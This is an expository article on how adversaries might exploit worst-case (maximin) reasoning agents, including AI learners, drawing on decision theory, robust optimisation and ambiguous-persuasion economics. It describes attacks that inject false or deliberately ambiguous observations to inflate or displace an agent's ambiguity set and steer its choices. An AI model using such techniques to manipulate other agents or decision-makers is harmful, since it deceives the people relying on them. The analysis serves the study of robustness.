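# How adversaries can exploit AI agents that reason about worst cases

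## What is a worst-case reasoner, and what would it mean to exploit one?

A worst-case reasoner is an agent that judges each action by the worst result it regards as plausible, then takes the action whose worst result is best. The agent may be a person, a company, an industrial controller or a machine-learning system. Economists use the idea to describe people who dislike betting at unknown odds. Statisticians and engineers use it to build systems that keep working when their underlying model is somewhat wrong, and a few AI safety researchers have proposed using it to make capable learning agents careful. In theory, an adversary could exploit such an agent because its choices depend on which bad possibilities it takes seriously. An adversary who can influence the evidence the agent sees might make an action look potentially disastrous and benefit when the agent avoids it.

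### Unknown odds and the maximin rule

The modern theory grew out of a puzzle about urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In that paper, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people break the standard axioms of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage had set out in 1954. Anyone who obeys those axioms acts as if every event had one definite probability.

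*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives the two-urn version. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject has no information about the proportions. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball wins $100. People are typically indifferent between betting on black and red within either urn, but for either colour they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

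No single probability fits this pattern. Someone who prefers black from urn A to black from urn B must think black less likely than 1/2 in urn B, and the same goes for red. The two probabilities for urn B then add up to less than one, although every ball in it is red or black. Economists call this preference for known probabilities over unknown ones ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, since a bet on urn A is risky too. In Ellsberg's fairly mild account, people choose as if bad outcomes were a little more likely than they estimate, without expecting the worst.

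In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so the subject considers a set of probabilities and values each bet at its minimum expected utility over that set. Suppose the set puts the chance of black between 0.4 and 0.6. The subject then treats a bet on black from urn B as having a 0.4 chance of winning. A bet on red is treated the same way, because red has a 0.4 chance when black has a 0.6 chance. Either bet on urn A counts as a 0.5 chance, so the subject prefers urn A both times.

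Written out, the rule is:

choose the action *a* that maximises the minimum, over all *p* in *P*, of Eₚ[u(a)]

Here u is utility, Eₚ is the expected value under the distribution p, and P is the ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions (or models of the world) that the agent treats as possible. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and an agent that follows it is a maximin agent.

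Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved the rule equivalent to a short list of axioms. The two most important are a weakened form of the usual independence axiom and uncertainty aversion. The first says that a person who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a sure payoff. The second says that a person indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Mixing is appealing because it can turn unknown odds into known ones. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. Anyone who satisfies these two axioms, along with routine conditions of ordering, continuity and monotonicity, chooses as if maximising a minimum over some set of probabilities.

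But the theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences and does not guarantee that the set is sensible or that it contains the true probability. An adversary can exploit an agent whose set fails either condition.

Few people seem to consider only the worst case. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided a budget among three assets, one that paid off with a known probability of 1/3 and two with unknown chances. One rule in the analysis puts some weight on the worst case and the rest on the best case. A weight of 1 on the worst case is full maximin, and a weight of 1/2 is neutral. The best-fitting weights clustered just above 1/2. Subjects also differed a good deal. This rule better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of them, while a model with one fixed probability for each state better explained those of 44.8 percent.

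*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, showed near-complete ambiguity aversion when choosing between a bet with a known 50/50 win rate and one with unknown odds. The same model followed expected value closely when the odds were stated. This is limited evidence of maximin reasoning, because the two bets were otherwise equal, and even a slight but consistent dislike of unknown odds would lead the model to choose the known bet nearly every time. The clear cases of maximin agents are those that engineers build on purpose.

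### The same rule in engineering and machine learning

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is the most developed of these. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines DRO as seeking the decision that minimises expected loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. This is the maximin rule with loss in place of utility. Early work built the set from a few summary facts. In 1958, for example, Herbert Scarf studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Much recent work instead uses a ball, which contains all the distributions within a chosen distance, the radius, of a reference distribution, usually the data in hand. A radius of zero means trusting the data completely.

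Robust control applies similar thinking to machines and other systems that must be controlled over time. Engineers design a controller that performs acceptably across a range of possible values for the system's parameters. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted the method to policies that must work despite errors in an economic model. In AI safety, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed a pessimistic agent, a learner that maximises worst-case value over its most probable world-models and may defer to a mentor.

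*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) sets out in detail how the economic and machine-learning versions of the rule correspond. It uses the metaphor of a game against a malignant Nature, which moves after the agent has chosen. It also notes that the size of the ambiguity set reflects both how little the agent knows and how cautious it is. An adversary therefore doesn't need to change how cautious the agent is if adding a few possibilities to the set will have the same effect on what it does.

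### A running example

The possible attacks are easier to compare in a small decision problem where an agent chooses between two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe always yields 1, while Risky yields 3 in a good state of the world and 0 in a bad one. The bad state has probability 1/2, so Risky yields 1.5 on average and is the better choice.

If q is the chance of the bad state, Risky has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q), which beats Safe whenever q is below 2/3. A maximin agent judges Risky by the highest q in its ambiguity set, so adding lower values to the set doesn't change its choice. If the set contains only q = 1/2, the agent takes Risky, as an ordinary expected-value maximiser would. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, the worst case for Risky is a payoff of 0, and the agent takes Safe. An agent whose set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 takes Risky, with a worst case of 1.2. An agent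 whose set contains 1/2 and 0.7 takes Safe, because Risky is worth only 0.9 at q = 0.7.

An expected-value maximiser who starts from q = 1/2 and then hears a rumour that the bad state is certain gives the rumour some weight w. Risky is then worth 1.5(1 − w), which is less than Safe only when w exceeds one third. The maximin agent does not weight the rumour this way. It either adds the possibility to its set or leaves it out, and adding it is enough to change the agent's choice. This suggests intuitively that cautious agents are easy to manipulate, but the strength of the argument depends on how hard it is to get a possibility into the set.

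### What the adversary can do, knows and wants

The adversary injects observations, which are messages, data points or physical objects that it places where the agent will take them as evidence. It cannot rewrite the agent's payoffs or decision rule. It also does not issue instructions, which excludes a familiar kind of attack on language models. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to simulate fear, it almost stopped gambling across the whole range of expected values they tried. The prompt changed how the model acted on the stated odds but left the odds the same. An injected observation can only change the agent's behavior by changing what it believes.

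How much the adversary knows varies with the setting. The nearest formal model of a strong adversary comes from robust statistics, which deals with corrupted data, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) applies it to DRO. The adversary inspects a sample of clean data, then replaces a fixed fraction of the points, less than half, with points of its own choosing. Peter Huber's older model assumes a weaker adversary. The data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one, so the contamination cannot depend on the particular points in the sample. A careful defender will also assume that the adversary knows the agent's payoffs and decision rule, since both may be public or easy to guess from past behaviour.

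Even an adversary that can say only true things may be able to exploit the agent. A true message of uncertain meaning can widen the agent's range of probabilities, whatever the message turns out to be. This effect is called dilation.

The running example can illustrate three aims an adversary may have. The adversary may want to stop the agent from acting. If Safe means doing nothing, a competitor gains when the agent passes up Risky. It may want to steer the agent toward an action it prefers, for example if Safe is the adversary's own product. Or it may want to take value from the agent directly. Suppose the adversary offers a sure 1.2 in exchange for whatever Risky yields. An agent with the single belief q = 1/2 declines, because Risky is worth 1.5 to it. An agent whose set contains every probability accepts, because 1.2 beats both Safe and Risky's worst case of 0. The adversary then pays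 1.2 for something worth 1.5 on average, for an average profit of 0.3. The agent still does better than it would have with Safe, so it may never notice that it was exploited.

### Attacks within the set and attacks on the set

A maximin agent's caution gives it a guarantee. Let a* be the action it picks, and let v be the minimum expected utility of a* over the distributions in P. If the true distribution is in P, the expected utility of a* is at least v. This guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the true distribution after seeing the agent's action, provided the adversary picks from within P.

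An adversary can instead change P. One way is to inflate the set, which means adding bad possibilities to it so that the agent becomes more cautious. Suppose the true value of q is 1/2 and the agent believes this, until an injected observation persuades it to admit every value from 1/2 to 1. The agent then switches to Safe. The guarantee still holds, because the larger set contains the truth and the agent receives the 1 it counted on, but the guaranteed amount has dropped from 1.5 to 1. The guarantee is a lower bound on the agent's payoff for a given set, so it doesn't protect the agent from an adversary who lowers that bound by enlarging the set.

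Displacing the set means moving it so that it no longer contains the truth, which leaves the agent wrongly confident. Suppose the true chance of the bad state is now 0.9, but doctored records convince the agent that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The worst case for Risky then appears to be 1.5, so the agent chooses it over Safe, which yields 1. Risky's true expected payoff is only 0.3, so the guarantee fails. The same records would also have fooled an ordinary expected-value maximiser, so displacement is a harm that caution fails to prevent. Inflation is more plausibly a weakness of caution itself.

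Both attacks depend on the set changing in response to what the agent observes, which it usually does in working systems. Cohen and Hutter's agent rebuilds its set from its entire interaction history. In DRO with a ball around the data, false data points move its centre.

Statisticians draw much the same distinction by asking when the adversary moves. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) hedges against a change in the environment after the decision, while robust statistics tries to correct contamination that happened before it. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) treats both as games against an adversary and likewise separates them by the timing of the attack. Because a DRO learner decides before the attack, it prepares for the worst distribution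 near its data. In robust statistics the data are already contaminated, so the statistician can be somewhat optimistic and look for the nearby distribution that fits best, assuming that the points that fit poorly are the corrupted ones.

A large enough ambiguity set can cover both kinds of attack, up to a point. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) considers training data in which a small share of points comes from an outlying distribution, and argues that a well-chosen radius keeps the true distribution inside the set. If so, the worst-case guarantee still applies even though the contamination has moved the set.

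This protection has a drawback, as the running example shows. Suppose the agent's records give an estimate of q = 1/2, and the agent knows that an adversary could have shifted that estimate by up to 0.2 in either direction. To be sure of including the true value, the agent must consider every value from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.7, Risky is worth 0.9, which is less than Safe, so the agent takes Safe even if nobody has tampered with the records. An adversary who only wanted to keep the agent from taking Risky would not have to inject anything, as long as the agent believed the adversary could.

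## How can a true but ambiguous message steer a cautious agent?

A sender can use dilation to enlarge an agent's ambiguity set while sending only true messages, and economists have worked out how much the sender can gain by doing so.

### How evidence can widen a range of beliefs

Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) illustrates dilation with two tosses of a coin. Each toss, taken alone, has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but the observer does not know how the two are related. Beauchêne, Li and Li's *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2018) uses the same example and suggests that the observer may be unsure because someone may have turned the coin over after the first toss.

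Let x be the probability that both tosses land heads. It can be anything from 0 (the second toss always comes out opposite to the first) to 1/2 (the two always match). Before the first toss, the observer gives heads on the second a probability of 1/2, because every distribution in the set agrees on that. If the first toss lands heads, Bayes' rule changes this probability to x divided by 1/2, or 2x, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the first toss lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − 2x, which has the same range. Either result therefore takes the observer from a precise belief about the second toss to total ignorance about it.

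Each distribution in the set behaves normally on its own. For any fixed x, one result of the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second by exactly as much as the other result lowers it. The range widens because the observer applies Bayes' rule to every distribution separately (prior-by-prior updating) and has no basis for discarding any of the answers. In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation adds no new uncertainty and only reveals that the observer never knew how the tosses are related.

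A true but ambiguous observation can change a cautious agent's choices. Suppose a maximin agent holds a ticket that pays $1 if the second toss lands heads. It values the ticket at 50 cents. After seeing the first toss, it values the ticket at nothing, so an adversary could show it the toss and then buy the ticket for a cent. The agent would have done better not to look. Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

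Dilation requires doubt about whether the evidence makes an event more or less likely. If an observation makes the event more likely under every distribution in the set, the event's probability range does not dilate. Some ambiguity sets are immune to dilation because of their shape, however large they are. But if a set allows even a tiny share of arbitrary contamination around a continuous reference distribution, as in Huber's model of corrupted data, some event will dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld thought that statisticians need not worry about this for the time being, since the events that dilate may not be the ones of interest. This is less reassuring when an adversary picks the evidence, because the adversary can look for evidence that dilates the event on which the agent's choice depends.

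### The drug maker and the physician

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the standard economic model of persuasion, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. In this model, a sender who cannot lie still has considerable influence over a receiver. The sender's only choice is which test to run. It must announce exactly how the test works and report the result. The receiver then updates on the result by Bayes' rule and acts.

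Beauchêne and colleagues apply the model to a company that sells a brand-name drug and a physician who could prescribe a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works. The generic either works just as well or is ineffective. Let p₀ be the physician's initial probability that the generic is ineffective, and p* the probability at which the generic's lower price no longer makes up for the risk. The physician starts with p₀ below p*, so they prescribe the generic.

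The company's best study always reports an ineffective generic as ineffective, and sometimes reports an effective one as ineffective too. It does the latter just often enough that a physician who reads "ineffective" ends up at exactly p* and switches, since the model breaks ties in the sender's favour. The physician therefore switches with probability p₀/p*. The company cannot do better, because a Bayesian's possible beliefs after the study must average to the belief before it, so someone who starts below p* cannot end up at p* or above after every possible report.

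Now suppose the physician is a maximin agent who updates prior by prior, and the company publishes its data but stays vague about how it generated them. The messages "effective" and "ineffective" can then be read either plainly or with their meanings swapped. If the physician knew which reading was right, either message would reveal whether the generic works. Since the physician does not know, the probability that the generic works is 0 on one reading and 1 on the other, so the posterior set is {0, 1} after either message. The worst case for the generic is that it fails, so the physician prescribes the brand-name drug whatever the study reports.

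In the formal model, the company gives both study designs to a trusted third party, who decides which one to run by drawing a ball from an urn of unknown composition. Neither side learns which ball the third party drew, so the company is not hiding anything it knows.

The result holds for any finite number of actions and states. Beauchêne and colleagues prove that if the sender likes the same action best in every state, and that action also has the best worst case for the receiver, an ambiguous test can get the receiver to choose it every time. An adversary who wants to stop a cautious agent will often meet both conditions, since doing nothing tends to have the best worst case.

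### The running example with an ambiguous test

Suppose a sender wants the agent in the running example to take Safe. A Bayesian agent initially gives the bad state a probability of 1/2 and switches to Safe when that probability reaches 2/3, so the sender can succeed with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The test that achieves this raises an alarm whenever the state is bad and half the time when it is good. The alarm sounds three quarters of the time, and the state is bad in two thirds of those cases, which is just enough to make the agent take Safe. When no alarm sounds, the state is certainly good and Risky yields 3. The test therefore changes the agent's action three quarters of the time but leaves its average payoff at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, the same as with no test.

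Against a maximin agent that updates prior by prior, the sender can use a test that identifies the state perfectly but reports it in an unknown code. A light comes on either only when the state is bad or only when it is good, and the agent doesn't know which. Whether the light is on or off, the agent thinks that q, the chance of the bad state, could be 0 or 1. Risky has a worst case of 0, so the agent takes Safe every time and gets 1. It would have averaged 1.5 if it had never looked at the light, and 2 if it had known the code, by taking Risky in the good state and Safe in the bad one.

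The agent's worst case changes with the message. It is the plain code when the light is on and the reversed code when the light is off. No single code justifies taking Safe both times, and an agent that settled on either code would take Risky half the time. The attack depends on this inconsistency. Cheng's *Ambiguous Persuasion: An Ex-Ante Formulation* (2020) proves that a maximin sender does no better with ambiguity than with Bayesian persuasion if the maximin receiver is dynamically consistent.

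The agent also has to be very unsure of the code. Suppose it thinks the probability r of the plain code lies in some range. Then q equals r when the light is on and 1 − r when it is off. The agent takes Safe in both cases only if the range includes both 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that puts r between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps taking Risky. It may be hard to create that much doubt about a familiar instrument, but easier with a new data source whose workings nobody has explained.

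### Steering an agent toward a riskier action

In the running example, ambiguity only pushes the agent toward the safe action. Beauchêne and colleagues show that it can also push the agent toward a risky action when it has more than two options. In their example, the company now sells both a reliable old drug and a more profitable new one, while a competitor sells a generic. The new drug may be good or poor.

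| Prescription | Company's payoff | Physician's payoff if the new drug is poor | Physician's payoff if it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's generic | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Old drug | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New drug | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The physician thinks the new drug is equally likely to be good or poor, and so prescribes the old one. The physician would switch to the generic if the chance that the new drug is good fell below 1/4, and to the new drug if it rose above 3/4. With an ordinary study, the company can move the physician's estimate to 1/4 half the time and to 3/4 the other half. It sells the old drug in the first case and the new drug in the second, for an average payoff of 1/2.

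The company would like favourable reports to be more common. But the physician's beliefs must still average 1/2, so unfavourable reports would have to be worse news. A study that raises the physician's belief to 3/4 two thirds of the time must lower it to 0 in the remaining third. A Bayesian physician who is sure that the new drug is poor prescribes the generic, which brings the company's average down to 1/3.

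Ambiguity removes this penalty. The company pairs the study that produces beliefs of 0 and 3/4 with the ordinary one that produces 1/4 and 3/4, and leaves the physician unsure which one produced the report. After an unfavourable report, the physician's set of possible beliefs is {0, 1/4}. The generic's worst case is now a belief of 1/4, where it is worth 2, the same as the old drug. The physician breaks ties in the company's favour and therefore prescribes the old drug. If the report actually comes from the study that produces beliefs of 0 and 3/4, the company's average payoff is 2/3.

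If the ordinary study is in use, the company still gets only 1/2, and a company that is itself a maximin agent would count on no more than that. Beauchêne and colleagues solve this problem with synonyms, which are different messages that lead to the same set of beliefs. The company adds a duplicate pair of messages and designs two schemes, both of which nearly always run the more favourable study. One scheme reports that study's results with the original messages and reserves the duplicates for the ordinary study. The other scheme swaps the two pairs. The physician does not know which scheme is in use, so any message might come from either study and the belief sets stay the same. The company's guaranteed payoff now approaches 2/3.

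The physician's average payoff is 2 with or without the ambiguous messages. Prescribing the generic after every unfavourable report would have raised it to nearly 2.33 under either scheme, so the physician has missed a gain that the study could have provided. The physician could easily fail to notice this, because the messages did not lower the average payoff.

### Using ambiguity to extract private information

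Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules, such as those of an auction, so that people with private information do what the designer wants. *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) adds a round of ambiguous messages before an ordinary mechanism. Bose and Renou explain the idea with an urn of 90 balls.

The example, with simpler labels than the original, has 60 red balls and 30 white ones. Each ball also carries a letter, K or L. Either all the red balls carry K and all the white ones L, or the other way round. Someone draws a ball and offers the agent two bets. Bet A pays 2 on red and 1 on white. Bet B pays 3 on red and 0 on white. Before learning anything about the ball, the agent prefers B, which pays 2 on average, to A, which pays about 1.67.

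Then the agent learns the letter. Whether it is K or L, the ball is certainly red or certainly white, depending on how the urn was made up. Bet A now has a worst case of 1 and bet B a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers A. This reverses its earlier preference, although it could have predicted that it would learn one of the two letters and that neither would tell it anything useful about the colour.

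The designer uses this reversal to get players to be honest. In the underlying game, bet A means reporting one's private information truthfully and bet B means lying. Lying has the higher average payoff, so no ordinary mechanism can get players to tell the truth. In the ambiguous mechanism, the players first report to a device, which sends each a coded message about the other's report. They then report again, and only this second report counts. The coded messages leave each player with the set {0, 1} about the other, under which telling the truth has the better worst case.

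Bose and Renou apply the method to a seller with two potential buyers. Suppose, for example, that a unit is worth 2 to a high-value buyer and 1 to a low-value buyer, and that making x units costs x²/2. The most efficient plan is to make two units if at least one buyer has a high value, and to sell them only to high-value buyers. If both buyers have low values, each gets half a unit. The seller would like to charge each buyer the full value of what that buyer gets.

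This plan fails with Bayesian buyers. An honest buyer always makes a profit of 0. A high-value buyer who claims a low value gets nothing and pays nothing if the other buyer has a high value. If the other buyer has a low value, the liar pays 1/2 for half a unit that is worth 1 to them. Lying is therefore profitable on average, so the seller has to leave high-value buyers some profit to keep them honest.

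After an ambiguous message, the worst case for a liar is that the other buyer certainly has a high value. Lying then yields 0, the same as honesty, so the buyer no longer has a reason to lie. In the equilibrium that Bose and Renou construct, all buyers tell the truth and the seller takes the whole surplus. The result extends to more buyers and more possible values and, with small changes, to auctions. But it depends on buyers choosing honesty when the worst cases tie. Lying never does worse than honesty for the high-value buyer and sometimes does better, so a buyer who broke ties by average payoff would lie.

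An agent can also defeat the designer by randomising. Bose and Renou's *Supplement to “Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Communication Devices”* (2014) describes two bets on an urn, with only two possible prizes. Bet A pays one prize on red and the other on white, and bet B swaps them. Once the agent knows the letter, the two bets have the same worst case. As with bets on Ellsberg's urn B, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between them, which gives it an even chance of each prize whatever the odds of red. This breaks the introductory example of the published paper. Bose and Renou can repair it by adding stages to the mechanism, but they leave open whether such a repair is always possible. A coin toss would not help with the earlier bets, because white is the worse colour for both.

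Alfredo Di Tillio, Nenad Kos and Matthias Messner instead put the ambiguity in the terms of sale, so the seller needs no separate message. As Bose and Renou describe this work, a single buyer does not know what outcome a given report will produce. This too lets the seller extract more surplus, and all of it if the buyer's possible valuations form a continuum.

### What limits the sender

A sender cannot put just any beliefs into the receiver's set. The splitting lemma of Beauchêne and colleagues states which ones are possible. Under each reading taken on its own, the beliefs that follow the various messages must average to the receiver's starting belief p₀:

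p₀ = Σₘ τₖ(m) pₖ(m), for every reading k

Here, under reading k, τₖ(m) is the probability of message m and pₖ(m) is the belief after it. Every message the sender uses must have a positive probability under every reading. Ambiguity gives the sender more options because the probabilities τₖ(m) may differ between readings. But if a message is bad news under some reading, another message must be good news under that reading.

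This can be a weak constraint. In the example with three drugs, suppose the physician initially believes the new drug has only a 1/8 chance of being good, and so prescribes the generic. The company can no longer produce just the sets {0, 1/4} and {3/4}, because beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 cannot average 1/8. It has to add a message after which the physician prescribes the generic. With synonyms, however, it can make that message very rare, and the company's payoff approaches 1/6, compared with −1/2 from the best ordinary study. In this case the ambiguity harms the physician, whose average payoff drops from 2.5 to about 2.

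When there are only two actions, ambiguity can help a sender steer the agent toward Safe but not toward Risky. Suppose the bad state in the running example has probability 0.8, so the agent takes Safe, and the sender wants it to take Risky. An ordinary test can achieve this 60 percent of the time by moving q to either 2/3 or 1. An ambiguous test can do no better, because a maximin agent takes Risky only if q is at most 2/3 under every reading, so the same 60 percent limit applies to each reading.

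The agent may also be able to refuse to listen. In the original running example, a sender that gets the agent to choose Safe with probability s leaves it with an expected payoff of at most s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. An agent that foresees this and insists on at least the 1.5 it could get without a message will not listen if s is above 3/4. This limits the sender to what it could get from a Bayesian agent. In other problems the sender keeps some advantage. In one from Beauchêne and colleagues, Bayesian persuasion is worth 1/2 to the sender, ambiguous messages that would benefit any receiver are worth 5/9, and ambiguous messages that only have to be acceptable to the receiver in question are worth 3/4.

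A maximin receiver that cannot refuse a message may do badly. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) studies receivers with different degrees of ambiguity aversion, with maximin as the limiting case. At that limit, a sender can come close to its best payoff without giving the receiver any benefit from communication, and the receiver's payoff may drop abruptly. Refusal is less practical for a working agent than for a physician deciding whether to attend a company's presentation, because an injected observation arrives mixed in with others that the agent needs.

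### When ambiguity helps both sides

Ambiguous messages can also benefit the receiver. In *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk*, Kellner and Le Quement (2017) consider a sender that cannot commit to a test. The sender already knows the state, a number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and can send any message without penalty. The receiver wants its action to match the state, while the sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b. The receiver knows this, so it distrusts precise claims. Without ambiguity, the sender can credibly reveal only which of a few intervals contains the state.

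In Kellner and Le Quement's model, the sender cuts each interval into a lower and an upper part and uses two messages for it. The colour of a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition determines which message stands for which part. A maximin receiver gives weight to both parts even if one is very small. For an interval from s to t cut at c, its best action is (s + t + c)/3. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.75 and the cut is at 0.6, the receiver chooses 0.45, whereas an ordinary receiver would choose the midpoint, 0.375. Caution makes the receiver act as though it partly shared the sender's preference for higher actions.

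The distortion hurts the receiver directly, but it also makes the sender willing to reveal more. Kellner and Le Quement prove that for every informative equilibrium of the ordinary game there is an ambiguous one that leaves both sides better off. Under their formulas, with b = 0.1 and no ambiguity, the sender can reveal only whether the state is above or below 0.3. The average squared distance from each side's ideal action is then about 0.031 for the receiver and 0.041 for the sender. If ambiguity raises the receiver's actions by 0.05, the dividing line can move to 0.4, which is more informative, and both distances fall to about 0.026.

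The receiver loses if the ambiguity brings no extra information. Kellner and Le Quement describe an equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing about the state and uses the urn only to push the receiver's action above 1/2. The sender gains at the receiver's expense, much as in the running example. Here too, the receiver avoids the loss if it can decline to listen and foresees how it would react to the message.

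How ambiguity affects the receiver therefore depends largely on what the receiver would have learned from a clear message. Beauchêne and colleagues analyse nearly the same game, but with a sender that can commit to a test. Without ambiguity, that sender's best policy is to reveal the state exactly, which is also ideal for the receiver. If ambiguous tests are allowed, the sender does better by dividing the range of states into equal intervals and obscuring the state within each one. The receiver then loses information that the sender would otherwise have revealed.

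## Does the weakness lie in caution or in how beliefs are updated?

The coded light in the running example keeps a maximin agent from ever taking Risky because the agent judges actions by their worst case and does so afresh after seeing the light, using beliefs it has updated prior by prior. The agent could still judge by the worst case but decide in advance how to respond to each message, and then stick to that decision. Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if, after every observation, it still wants to do what its best advance plan prescribed. An expected-value maximiser that uses Bayes' rule is always dynamically consistent, but a maximin agent that updates prior by prior often isn't.

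### What a plan is worth in advance

Before looking at the light, the agent has four simple plans. Their average payoffs depend on the code.

| Plan | Plain code (light on means bad) | Reversed code | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Risky | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky only when the light is off | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky only when the light is on | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

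The plan "Always Risky" has the best worst case, and no random mixture of plans does better. A consistent agent therefore ignores the light and always takes Risky. The sender wants it to take Safe and never succeeds, although an ordinary test would have worked three quarters of the time.

Cheng's *Ambiguous Persuasion* uses the same problem with rescaled payoffs, presenting it as a voter's choice between the status quo and a new policy. Cheng reports that Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva gave this problem to laboratory subjects, most of whom chose the action that was best in advance. Cheng takes this as a sign that many people update consistently. The choice alone doesn't prove this, because someone who thought the two codes equally likely would make the same choice.

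### Cheng's theorem

The example is an instance of a general result. Suppose the sender announces a set of possible tests, and neither side knows which one will produce the message. The receiver then picks a plan, which gives the probability of each action after each message. Both sides are maximin agents, so each judges a plan by the lowest average payoff it could get from that plan under any test in the set, and the receiver picks the plan that makes its own lowest payoff as high as possible. Cheng proves that the sender's best payoff is then exactly what it could get from Bayesian persuasion, where it announces a single test.

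The first step of the proof treats the receiver's problem as a game against Nature, which picks the test that hurts the receiver most. It is usually an advantage to move second in such a game. But the receiver's payoff is linear in the plan and linear in the test, and both can be mixed freely. Under these conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of moves makes no difference:

max over f of min over π of U_r(π, f) = min over π of max over f of U_r(π, f)

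It follows that some test π* in Π is the worst test for the receiver's best plan f*, and f* is the best plan against π*. The cautious plan f* is therefore also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian who knows that π* is in use. In the running example, π* is a light whose code is decided by a fair coin. This light carries no information about the state, so a Bayesian who saw it would take Risky every time.

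The second step concerns the sender. Because π* belongs to Π, the sender's worst case over Π can be no better than its payoff under π*:

min over π of U_s(π, f*) ≤ U_s(π*, f*)

If the sender had announced π* alone, the receiver would still have been willing to follow f*, and the sender would have done at least as well. Since π* is an ordinary test, the sender's payoff from it cannot exceed the best payoff possible under Bayesian persuasion.

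Cheng extends the theorem to receivers with milder forms of ambiguity aversion, so this kind of caution does not by itself give a maximin sender anything to exploit. The gains in the previous section came from the gap between what the receiver would have planned and what it did after the message. But the theorem does not rule out ordinary persuasion, so a sender can still influence a consistent agent with a well-designed alarm.

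### A sender who is less worried about the worst case

The second step of the proof assumes that the sender judges its own scheme by the worst case, but an attacker has no particular reason to do so. Cheng, Peter Klibanoff, Sujoy Mukerji and Ludovic Renou drop this assumption in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*. They keep the receiver consistent and let both sides have any degree of ambiguity aversion short of full maximin.

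In the paper's main example, a banking regulator designs a stress test and an investor reacts to it. The banks are equally likely to be weak or sound. Each cell gives the regulator's payoff, then the investor's.

| Investor's action | Banks weak | Banks sound |
|---|---|---|
| First project | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Second project | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Speculation | −4, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator and the investor both want the second project when the banks are sound. When the banks are weak, the regulator wants the first project, but an investor who was sure of the weakness would speculate. The investor accepts the first project only if the chance that the banks are sound is at least 1/5. The regulator's best ordinary test therefore recommends the first project whenever the banks are weak and a quarter of the time when they are sound, so an investor who gets that recommendation believes the chance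 that the banks are sound is exactly 1/5. The regulator's average payoff from this test is 1.25.

This test is equivalent to a lottery that runs a fully revealing test with probability 3/4 and otherwise runs an empty one, which always recommends the first project. If the investor follows the recommendations, both sides get 1.5 from the revealing test and 0.5 from the empty one. If the regulator leaves it ambiguous which test will run, an ambiguity-averse investor gives extra weight to the empty one, because it would regret that test. For one particular degree of aversion, the investor treats a weight of 0.78 on the revealing test as if it were 0.75. The investor still follows the recommendations, and a regulator who is neutral about ambiguity gets 1.28 on average.

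How much aversion on the sender's side would cancel this gain? The answer depends on an ambiguity premium, which the paper calls a probability premium. Let λ be the weight on the better test in the ordinary lottery, here 0.75. Let u_H and u_L be the sender's payoffs from the better and worse tests, and let u be their average with weights λ and 1 − λ. A concave function φ represents the sender's attitude to ambiguity, with more curvature for more aversion. The premium is

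ρ = [φ(u) − λφ(u_H) − (1 − λ)φ(u_L)] / [φ(u_H) − φ(u_L)]

The premium ρ is the extra probability of the better test that would just compensate the sender for facing ambiguity. The sender gains if ρ is smaller than the extra weight that the receiver's aversion makes possible, which is 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03 in the example. A neutral sender has a premium of 0 and always gains from such a split. As the sender's aversion approaches full maximin, the premium approaches 1 − λ, or 0.25, and the gain disappears, as Cheng's theorem requires. The sender need not be less averse than the receiver. Cheng and colleagues give a version of the example in which the sender has the larger premium and still gains.

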